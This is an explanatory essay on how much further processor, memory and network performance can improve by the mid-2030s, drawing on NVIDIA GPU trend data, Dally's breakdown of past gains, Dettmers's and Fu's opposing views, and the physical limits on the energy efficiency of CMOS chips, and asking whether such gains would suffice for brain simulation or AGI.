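# How much better processors, storage and networks can still get by the mid-2030s, and whether that would be enough for brain simulation or artificial general intelligence

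## What would a 10- to 100-fold gain in ten years mean?

Processors, storage and networks have improved exponentially for decades, and forecasters disagree about how much improvement remains. One estimate is that existing technologies can improve another 10- to 100-fold over the coming decade. Tim Dettmers, a researcher who specialises in running AI models on graphics processors, defended the upper figure in *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. He thought a 100-fold gain would be far too little for a machine to match human intelligence.

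The forecast is relevant to two long-standing goals, brain simulation and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A brain simulation is a running computer model of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. AGI here means an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and Dettmers's is unusually strict.

Something that grows steadily by a factor of G over ten years grows by a factor of G^(1/10) each year. A tenfold gain therefore requires growth of 26% a year, doubling about every three years, and a 100-fold gain requires 58% a year, doubling about every year and a half.

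A 10- to 100-fold gain in ten years would be roughly ordinary by historical standards. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that performance had grown "by some metrics" ten-fold every five years, or 100-fold a decade. It also reports a speedup of four orders of magnitude since 1980 at the same or a lower price, which is only about 20-fold a decade. Moore's law in its popular form, a doubling every two years, gives 32-fold a decade, almost exactly the middle of the 10- to 100-fold range on a logarithmic scale.

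Dettmers's version is pessimistic because he meant a ceiling, not a pace. Headroom is the factor by which a technology can still improve before it reaches a stated limit. With 100-fold headroom, a technology that improves 58% a year reaches the limit in ten years, and one that improves 26% a year reaches it in twenty. One can consistently accept the pace and reject the ceiling.

### Better at what?

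"Better" can mean at least four things. A chip can do more operations per second, more operations per second per dollar (price-performance), or more operations per joule of energy (energy efficiency). A whole machine, with thousands of chips plus their memory and network, can also finish a real job sooner.

A processor's speed can grow much more than its speed per dollar or per joule. Suppose a manufacturer in 2036 sells a processor made of twenty pieces of silicon in one package, each five times as fast as a present-day piece at the same price and power. That processor would be 100 times as fast as a present-day one with a single piece, but the gain per dollar and per joule would be only 5-fold.

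Datacenter chips have been improving at something like this rate. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured two decades of chips from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the world's AI computing. They counted floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications on numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FP64, FP32 and FP16 mean that each number is stored in 64, 32 or 16 bits. An operation on fewer bits takes fewer computing resources but is less exact. The last column below converts the paper's doubling times into gains per decade.

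| Quantity, per chip | Doubling time (years) | Gain in ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 operations per second | 1.43 | 127-fold |
| FP32 operations per second | 1.67 | 64-fold |
| FP64 operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 | 29- to 6-fold |
| Off-chip memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 8-fold |
| Release price | 5.03 | 4-fold |
| Power consumption | 15 | 1.6-fold |

So the same line of products has gained more than 100-fold a decade at low-precision arithmetic and perhaps 6-fold at the high-precision arithmetic that many scientific simulations use. Dividing the FP16 gain by the growth in price gives about 32-fold per dollar, and dividing by the growth in power gives about 80-fold per joule. These estimates are crude because each trend was fitted separately, but their ranking matches Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that performance per watt grew faster than performance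 per dollar.

Whole machines are harder to put in such a table. Their owners can make them faster by spending more on chips, without any progress in the technology. The chips also run below their full combined speed because they have to wait for each other's data.

### From switches to operations per second

The National Research Council volume reduces computing to four actions: moving data, creating new data from old through arithmetic and logic, storing and retrieving data, and choosing what to do next. All four are done with transistors, which are switches without moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Two switches in a row perform the logical operation AND, because current passes only if both are on, while two side by side perform OR, because current passes if either is on. Engineers build adders from a few dozen such switches and multipliers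 from thousands. Nearly all chips today use a circuit style called CMOS, which pairs switches of opposite types so that current flows mainly when a signal changes.

A processor fetches an instruction from memory, loads the numbers it refers to, combines them and stores the result. A clock signal synchronizes these steps, ticking a few billion times per second in a modern processor. The speed in FLOP/s, operations per second, is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each completes per tick times the ticks per second. NVIDIA's "tensor cores", which it introduced in 2017 for the matrix arithmetic of AI, show how much the number of operations per tick can increase. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, an ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per tick, while a first-generation tensor core did 64 of each.

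Engineers could shrink these circuits so far because a digital signal only has to be detectable. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares it to a pile of sand on a table. If the only question is whether there is a pile, half the sand will do, and then half of that. A battery can't shrink this way without losing capacity, because storing a given amount of energy takes a given number of atoms. Because chips are flat, the number of components that fit in a given area grows with the square of the manufacturing equipment's precision. After 25 doublings of the number of components, the equipment has to be about 5,800 times more precise, and the same area holds 33 million times as many components.

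For about three decades, smaller also meant faster and cooler. Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the recipe in the early 1970s. Shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same proportion. Then:

- each transistor takes half the area, so twice as many fit;
- it switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster;
- the energy of one switching, which goes as capacitance times voltage squared, falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third.

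Each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often and using about a third of the energy per switch, so it did 2.8 times as much switching for the same power. With a new generation every two years, that compounds to about 180-fold in a decade.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because leakage current had become a large share of a chip's power, and designers had to stop lowering the supply voltage. Lowering it also requires lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on, and the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rises exponentially as the threshold falls. With the supply voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its previous dimensions saves only about 30% of the energy per switching, instead of two thirds. Five such generations improve energy efficiency by a factor of about 6, not 180. These figures are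 idealised, as the voltage has fallen slightly since the mid-2000s. Clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles per second, and designers used the extra transistors to add arithmetic units that work in parallel.

That factor of 6 is below the bottom of the 10-to-100 range, so shrinking transistors alone will not improve energy efficiency 10-fold in a decade, even with a new generation every two years. The rest has to come from design changes: specialising circuits, using fewer bits per number and moving data shorter distances.

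Moore's law, which often gets the credit for all of this, is a much narrower claim about the number of components on an integrated circuit. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, plotted that number in 1965. According to Brooks, he had four real data points, from 8 components in 1962 to 64 in 1965. He projected that the number would keep doubling every year until 1975, and it did. Later versions lengthened the doubling time to two years or a little more and applied it to other things, such as switching speed, memory per chip or disk capacity. The original doesn't cover energy use or how fast a program runs. It is also not a law of nature. Brooks describes how memory makers used it as a timetable, since each of them knew when customers would expect the next size of chip.

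This is why experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether Moore's law is alive. Brooks, who is counting components, declares it over on the ground that they can't be halved in size again. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who are counting operations per second, write that GPU progress has surpassed it.

### Where the data sits

An arithmetic unit needs memory to supply its numbers, and no single kind of memory is fast, large and cheap, so designers combine several kinds in a hierarchy. Registers are closest to the arithmetic unit, followed by SRAM, which is on the processor chip itself. SRAM uses about six transistors per bit and has an access time of around a nanosecond, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip holds only megabytes of it. DRAM comes next, on separate chips. It uses one transistor and one tiny capacitor per bit, which makes it far denser than SRAM, but it is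 about a hundred times slower to access. The best GPUs use a form of DRAM called HBM (high-bandwidth memory), in which manufacturers stack the dies right beside the processor. Flash drives come after DRAM, with access times of something like a ten-thousandth of a second, and then magnetic disks, which take several thousandths.

Every step in moving data has a bandwidth, which is how much data moves per second, and a latency, which is how long the first piece takes to arrive. Capacity is separate from both and can cost very little. A participant in the LessWrong thread gave an example using 2020 hardware. NVIDIA's A100 GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory and could read it at 1.6 terabytes per second, or 40 times through the whole memory each second. About $40,000 would buy 350 terabytes of flash, nearly 9,000 times as much. But the entire array would deliver only 1 to 2 terabytes per second, so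 reading it once would take three to six minutes, and no single GPU could take in data at that rate anyway. Storage capacity can therefore grow 100-fold without speeding up a processor that is limited by how fast data reaches it.

Links between chips form a similar hierarchy. The fastest connect pieces of silicon inside one package, slower ones connect the GPUs in one machine, and network cables and switches connect the machines. With each step outward, bandwidth falls, latency rises and moving data takes more energy.

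### Dettmers's ceiling

Dettmers most likely posted his comment in the second half of August 2020. Other participants dated their edits 23 and 26 August, and the organisers took their last snapshot of the forecasts on 1 September. He wrote that his opinion had not changed in five years, which fits the July 2015 date of his essay *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (Dettmers, 2015). His forum profile, tim_dettmers, lists him as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research.

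In the thread, 14 people gave probabilities for when human-level AGI would arrive. Their combined median was June 2047, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review by one of the organisers. Dettmers was an outlier who thought AGI physically impossible on classical computers. He left a chance that quantum computers would achieve it between 2035 and 2037, and otherwise expected it never to arrive. His forecast depends largely on his definition of AGI, which excludes systems that make "silly" mistakes. He said that if a system only had to beat people on average, he would roughly agree with another participant, Ethan Perez, who gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would produce such a system between 2024 and 2037.

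The hardware argument is a list of physical limits:

- Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms.
- A given area of chip can shed only so much heat.
- The finer the pattern that a manufacturer prints with light, the more defects it contains.
- Light covers only a certain distance per second, so a cluster of machines has a maximum useful size. Doubling the number of GPUs, he noted, sometimes doubled the training time.
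- The speed of SRAM does not keep up with its size.

He expected the industry to reach all these limits "within a couple of years". He did not explain how he arrived at two orders of magnitude, and he did not give a ten-year horizon. He also thought that AI models built to spread better over many chips would bring "another 1-2 orders of magnitude", so the total gain he expected, including software, may be closer to a thousand-fold or more.

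Some of this can be checked. The date now looks wrong, because AI models have improved enormously since 2022, though this is partly because companies bought many more chips, which is little evidence about the limits on each one. Dettmers also said in a follow-up that three-dimensional memory offered only "a couple of layers extra" and was barely worth making. HBM is such a product, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit it with increasing the memory size and bandwidth of datacentre GPUs. The manufacturing limit is real, but chipmakers can work around it. NVIDIA's chips had grown close to the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once, and from 2024 the company joined two of them in one package. That raises speed per chip much more than speed per joule, so heat is probably the limit to watch. Published figures for energy per operation, SRAM density and the size of working clusters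 can test the other items, except the atomic limit, which needs a calculation.

The speed of light is the weakest of the proposed barriers to brain-like computing. As another participant in the thread observed, a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of the moon could therefore keep pace with a brain. Light does constrain a chip that runs at three billion cycles a second, because it travels only 10 centimetres per cycle. But this limit affects machines that run much faster than brains, and designers can give up some of that speed.

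Dettmers also never said which kind of "better" he meant. His limits concern what engineers can physically build. In a discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021), one reader objected that none of these limits stops the price from falling, because manufacturers keep learning and expanding their factories even if the chip stays the same. That seems right, and it means that 100-fold could be a fair ceiling on gains per joule but too low for gains per dollar. Byrnes himself disputed the 2015 essay's estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s for the human brain, which he thought was much too high, and did not contest the hardware argument.

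Dettmers's conclusion depends on the answers to two questions, and he could be wrong about either one alone. Can processors, storage and networks still improve 10- to 100-fold, and on which measure? Would a gain of that size be enough to simulate a human brain or reach AGI by about the mid-2030s?

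## How much of the past decade's gain in processors can be repeated?

Another ten years at NVIDIA's historical pace would easily make processors 10 to 100 times faster, at least for low-precision arithmetic. But much of the past gain came from changes that engineers can make only once. For example, switching from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers saves 28 bits and leaves only 4 to cut.

### The measured rates

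Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 datacentre GPUs that NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity against time, which amounts to assuming that the quantity grew by the same percentage every year. The 127-fold gain per decade in FP16 speed comes from such a fit. They also fitted the ratios of speed to price, power and memory bandwidth. Operations per second per watt equals operations per joule. The last column converts their rates into ten-year gains.

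| Ratio | Growth per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed per watt, fastest chip of each year | 55.4% | 82-fold |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% | 31-fold |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 31.3% | 15-fold |
| FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth | 32.5% | 17-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, fastest chip of each year | 19.4% | 6-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 7.8% | 2-fold |

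The fastest chips' FP16 performance grew 68.7% a year, only a little slower than that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But buyers now pay for part of the improvement. The release price of NVIDIA's fastest model rose 22.7% a year, or nearly 8-fold in a decade, and its power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

The price data are unreliable. NVIDIA doesn't usually announce an official price for its best chips, large customers negotiate their own, and about a third of the GPUs had to be left out of the per-dollar fits. The speeds are theoretical peaks, which assume a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. This probably distorts the levels more than the growth rates.

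A bigger problem for forecasting is a jump in the middle of the FP16 series. Before 2016 the chips had no FP16 hardware and processed FP16 numbers at FP32 speed, so the series uses FP32 speed for those years. FP16 hardware arrived in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and together they raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Growth of 62% a year multiplies speed about 6,000 times in 18 years. Without the tenfold jump, growth would be about 35-fold per decade instead of 127-fold.

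Researchers who treat tensor cores differently find slower growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed 170 devices, kept tensor operations separate, and found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year. Baily and colleagues, who study AI's effect on productivity, left tensor cores out and found that the price of computing fell about 24% a year. Over ten years, these rates multiply computing per dollar by 14 and 16, about half the 31-fold gain in the table. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT pool tensor cores with other cores because both take up space on the same chip. That seems right for describing the past decade, but the lower figures are probably a better guide to the next one, because the gain from introducing tensor cores can't be repeated.

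NVIDIA also made room for low-precision arithmetic by cutting back on 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). Its FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, and the B300 of 2025 has very few FP64 units. This was a choice, since AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at FP64. But NVIDIA can reassign that chip area to tensor cores only once, and the change hurts anyone whose simulation needs 64-bit numbers.

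### Multiplying out the thousandfold gain

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown of where the speed came from. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a keynote at the chip conference Hot Chips, compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100. The K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 could do 4,000 trillion, which is a gain of about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed it to four sources:

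16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (smaller transistors) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second. The factors became 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 × 2, where the last 2 is for the second piece of silicon in the package. Their product is 4,800, which he rounded to 5,000. He put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the chip's power consumption must have risen about fourfold. He still used the 5,000-fold figure in a June 2026 talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) at the National University of Singapore.

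The factor of 16 for number formats is larger than the fourfold reduction in bits, from 32 to 8. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small product for every pair of digits, and a multiplier circuit does much the same with bits, so using a quarter as many bits cuts the work by a factor of about 16. In Dally's energy table for an old manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit integer one takes 0.2. He credited the step from 8 bits to 4 with only another factor of 2, presumably because the chip also has to store and move the numbers, and that work falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

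Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules fetching an instruction, decoding it and fetching its operands, whatever the instruction does. The arithmetic in one FP16 multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does a whole block of multiply-adds, which takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead drops to 22%, or 16% for the 8-bit version. Little more can be gained this way, because removing the last of that overhead would make the chip only 1.16 times as efficient.

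Sparsity means that many of the numbers in an AI model are zero, and the chip can skip them. NVIDIA's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring values. It doubles the peak speed, but only for models trimmed to fit the pattern.

| Source | Dally's factor, 2012 to 2024 | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, FP32 to FP4 | 32 | two halvings at most, with large errors |
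| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 1.16 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | repeatable while manufacturers keep shrinking them |
| Sparsity | 2 | perhaps another 2, for some models |
| Second piece of silicon | 2 | repeatable, at extra cost and power |

Two sources contributed a factor of 400 to the 4,800-fold gain, and both are nearly exhausted. The other three, which engineers may be able to repeat, contributed a factor of 12. Smaller transistors, which also save energy, have given only a factor of 3 in twelve years.

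### Huang's law

This kind of progress is popularly called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column made it popular. There are several versions of the law. The one Huang presented in 2024 shows a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion FP16 operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second on the B200 of 2024.

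Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison mixes number formats and rests on five chips. They calculate that it implies growth of 138% a year, compared with 73% for the fastest trend in their own data (FP16 with sparsity). Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so 20,000 trillion operations in FP4 with sparsity correspond to 10,000 trillion without it, and to about 2,500 trillion in FP16. The gain at constant precision is then 132-fold, which is still very fast, although the P100 was also the last chip before tensor cores.

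The objection matters more for predicting the future than for describing the past. An FP4 operation does replace an FP16 operation for some purposes, and its users did get the speed. But extending the 138% trend for ten years assumes that the number of bits will keep falling, which it can't do for much longer.

### Why four bits is near the end

Four bits can represent 16 values. With 4-bit integers, the worst rounding error on Dally's slides is 33%, because a number like 1.5 has to become 1 or 2. He prefers a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. This cuts the worst error to 9%. But at the same range, each bit removed from the logarithmic format roughly doubles the worst error, to about 17% with three bits and 33% with two.

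AI models can work with such coarse numbers partly because engineers give each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. These scale factors take up proportionally more memory as the numbers shrink. An 8-bit scale factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, which increases the size of a 4-bit number by an eighth and a 2-bit number by a quarter. Dettmers, who did much of the research on this, says that his work on low-bit formats has already identified the best combinations of bits and group sizes, that chipmakers have adopted them, and that any further change will trade memory against speed.

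Even if one-bit arithmetic worked for everything, moving to it from 4-bit arithmetic would take only two halvings. If each halving doubled speed, the gain would be a factor of 4, compared with the factor of 32 that number formats have given since 2012. Developers are already using 4-bit formats. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, reports that DeepSeek's V4 model comes with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

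Over the next decade, processors might come to do about 12 times as much computation per joule, if smaller transistors give another factor of 2.5, sparsity gives 2, more efficient number formats give 2, and removing the remaining instruction overhead gives 1.16. This estimate is a guess, and the factor for transistors is the least certain.

Dally's forecast is similar. In 2024 he expected another 10-fold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold from more efficient and specialised AI models. He gave no date. He did not include smaller transistors, which would raise the hardware gain to 25-fold if they added a factor of 2.5. Merritt reports that Dally was confident Huang's law would continue. Yet his 10-fold is at the bottom of the 10-to-100 range, and chips that double in speed every year would use it up in a little over three years.

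His team built a small test chip for running AI models that gives the number some support. Made in a 5-nanometre process, it does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt. The B200 does about 20 trillion per watt at its peak, so the test chip is nearly five times as efficient, with transistors that are no better. But the test chip has no large external memory to feed, and it reaches this figure at its lowest voltage. Its clock ranges from 152 million to 1,760 million ticks per second, and the lowest voltage presumably goes with the slowest clock. A datacentre run that way would need more than ten times as much silicon for the same speed, so it would gain energy efficiency but lose speed per dollar.

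### Dettmers says the gains are over

Dettmers has become gloomier since 2020. In his blog essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he writes that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He thinks that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that chipmakers have since added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit precision, tensor cores, HBM, a unit that speeds up copying data within the chip, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision. He does allow for better HBM and for packaging that makes chips cheaper to produce. He expects improvements to whole racks of machines to run out in 2026 or 2027.

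Dettmers's underlying argument is that a chip has to bring numbers together from different places to compute anything useful, and smaller transistors help much less with this movement than with arithmetic. Designers now devote most of a chip's area to memory. He says it would be easy but pointless to put 10 exaflops (10^19 operations per second) on one chip, because the memory could not supply the numbers fast enough.

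The list of features does not fit his date very well. Del Sozzo and colleagues date FP16 hardware and HBM to 2016 and tensor cores to 2017, so half the features that supposedly followed the peak came before it. He also leaves out sparsity and the second piece of silicon, although both would strengthen his case that the gains are one-off.

A better test is to compare chips using the same number format. The V100 of 2017 already had tensor cores and could do 125 trillion FP16 operations per second. The B200 of 2024 can do about 2,500 trillion without sparsity. That is a 20-fold gain in seven years, none of it from smaller number formats or the introduction of tensor cores. The price of NVIDIA's fastest chips grew about fourfold over seven years on the trend Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, so performance per dollar rose about 5-fold, or 25% a year. The V100 drew up to 300 watts and the B200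 draws up to 1,000, so performance per joule rose about 6-fold.

At those rates, performance would improve about 9-fold per dollar and 13-fold per joule over ten years, well below the long-run figures of 31 and 82. The per-dollar figure is less reliable because it uses a price trend instead of the prices of these two chips. NVIDIA's prices also include its profit, so the cost of producing a given speed may have fallen faster than the price of buying it.

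Dettmers is much closer to the truth about memory. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year across all the GPUs in the MIT data. Among the fastest GPUs it grew 5.6% a year, which is less than 2-fold in a decade. Performance per dollar has therefore almost stalled for programs limited by memory bandwidth.

The essay is also more consistent with his 2020 forecast than it appears. When he allowed for another 100-fold gain, the A100 was new, and by Dally's count it could do at most 1,248 trillion operations per second. The B200 reached 20,000 trillion four years later, so chipmakers had already achieved a 16-fold gain by 2024. That leaves about a sixfold gain within his forecast.

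### Fu says the chips are mostly idle

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, disagrees with Dettmers about how much room is left. He leads the team at the computing company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his main point, which is that state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic speed, and that inference, the running of a finished model, often uses less than 10%. Better software and training in FP4 could each recover some of this unused speed. Fu adds that today's models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced a model.

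Dettmers and Fu debated this in January 2026 in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. Dettmers based his argument on memory movement, and Fu based his on utilisation.

At 20% utilisation, perfect software could make training at most five times as fast, and real software would achieve less. The 20% figure is also in doubt. Fu cites DeepSeek-V3 as one of the models, but *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, calculates about 37% for it. The two figures may differ only because they are measured against different peak speeds. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, which its chips run twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so 37% of the 16-bit peak is 18.5% of the FP8 peak. If that is the explanation, part of the speedup implied by Fu's figure is FP8 speed that DeepSeek had already tried to use and could not fully exploit.

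Still, software makes existing chips faster. Dally showed results from MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests, in which software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training within two and a half years. So another factor of 2 or 3 in training speed seems plausible.

Inference is harder to judge. Utilisation below 10% suggests room for a more than 10-fold gain, but the arithmetic units are often idle because they are waiting for data from memory. For each new word, the processor has to read the language model's weights from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Good software can serve many users with one reading, which helps a lot when there are many users, but it cannot increase memory bandwidth. So low utilisation is partly evidence for Dettmers's view, because one would expect it if chipmakers kept adding arithmetic units that memory cannot keep supplied with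 data.

Fu's point about lagging models is a good reason to expect better models from chips that NVIDIA has already sold, but it has no bearing on how fast the next chip will be. Higher utilisation is also a one-off gain, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%. If software increases the useful arithmetic per joule by a factor of 2 or 3 and hardware increases it by a factor of 12 to 25, a training run in the mid-2030s might do 24 to 75 times as much useful arithmetic per joule as one does today.

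## How close are processors to the limits set by physics?

Physics probably allows the 12- to 25-fold gain in arithmetic per joule described above as plausible for the next decade, but researchers disagree about how much more is possible. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that ordinary chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) estimates that better circuits could still bring about a 10-fold gain. Both estimates build on the energy a computer must use for a single bit.

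### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this takes heat of at least

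kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

at 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature. One joule therefore pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Ordinary chips need much more energy than this to work reliably. A transistor holds back electrons with an energy barrier, and random thermal motion carries some of them over it. The chance of crossing a barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT), so a barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, giving about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for an error every second. Limiting errors to one a second takes a barrier of about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10^-19 joules. This crude estimate falls well within the range of published estimates that Ho and colleagues collected, 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules. An ordinary chip turns nearly all of this energy into heat each time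 a transistor switches.

### Adding up the energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues write the energy of one arithmetic operation as the sum of a cost for transistors and a cost for wires:

E = Q × N_T + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy used each time a transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch. Charging a wire to voltage V and discharging it turns CLV² of energy into heat, where L is the wire's length and C is its capacitance per metre. N is the number of wires. The estimates are for 4-bit operations, which take the least energy.

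| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Transistors switched, N_T | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m |
| Length per wire, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

To estimate the number of transistors, they start from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, for a total of 368. They round this down to 300, since engineers can often save a few transistors by designing the circuit as a whole. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each tick, which gives the low end of 30. The high end of 3,000 allows ten times as many transistors, to cover control and other overheads,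 and assumes that all of them switch. They check that overhead against the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per tick. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit operations, that third is about ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Capacitance is the hardest of the quantities to reduce. It has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007, because it hardly depends on the size of the wire. Engineers can surround wires with a better insulator, but the usual one, silicon dioxide, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1, so this can reduce capacitance by at most a factor of 4. The low end of the range assumes a reduction by a factor of 10, which is very optimistic.

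Wire length depends on how closely manufacturers can pack transistors. Present chips have about 240 nanometres of charged wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates. In the industry roadmap, that spacing shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which at the same ratio would mean 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. The low end of the wire-length range assumes transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates about as long as one repeat of silicon's crystal lattice. Ho and colleagues also assume one wire per switched transistor, so N has the same range as N_T.

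Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the roadmap lowers this to 0.6. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, making the two states hard to distinguish. Studies of real multiplier circuits found that they are most efficient near 0.2 volts. Below that, they run so slowly that the extra energy lost to leakage exceeds the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Ho and colleagues otherwise leave out leakage as negligible, but they note that this is valid only while the voltage stays high enough.

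With every quantity at its geometric midpoint, the calculation is:

- transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 J
- wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10^-17 J
- total: 1.07 × 10^-16 J, or about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule

Ho and colleagues also drew random values from all the ranges many times, which gave a distribution with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15, about half the figure for the midpoint case. The mean is lower because the total energy is the sum of two parts, so a low value for one can't fully offset a high value for the other. Suppose the two parts have equal midpoints, and each part is equally likely to be ten times its midpoint or a tenth of it. If both are high, the total is 10 times the midpoint total, and if both are low, it is a tenth. But if one is high and the other low, the total is still about 5 times the midpoint total. The geometric mean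 of the four combinations is therefore about 2.25 times the midpoint total.

### How much of the 200-fold is left

A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so at 16 bits the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 does about 10^15 such operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which puts the ceiling 207 times higher. The distribution of estimates for the ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5 in each direction, which Ho and colleagues round to a range of 50- to 1,000-fold. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true ceiling lies outside that range.

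NVIDIA has since released faster chips. It lists the newest, Rubin, at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 35,000 trillion 4-bit ones, both without sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives Rubin's power rating as 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. The table compares three generations with the ceiling at both precisions. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware, so it does 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed.

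| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | Factor left | 4-bit operations per joule | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 | 2.8 × 10^12 | about 1,700 |
| B200 (2024) | 2.5 × 10^12 | about 120 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 470 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 × 10^12 | about 170 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310 |

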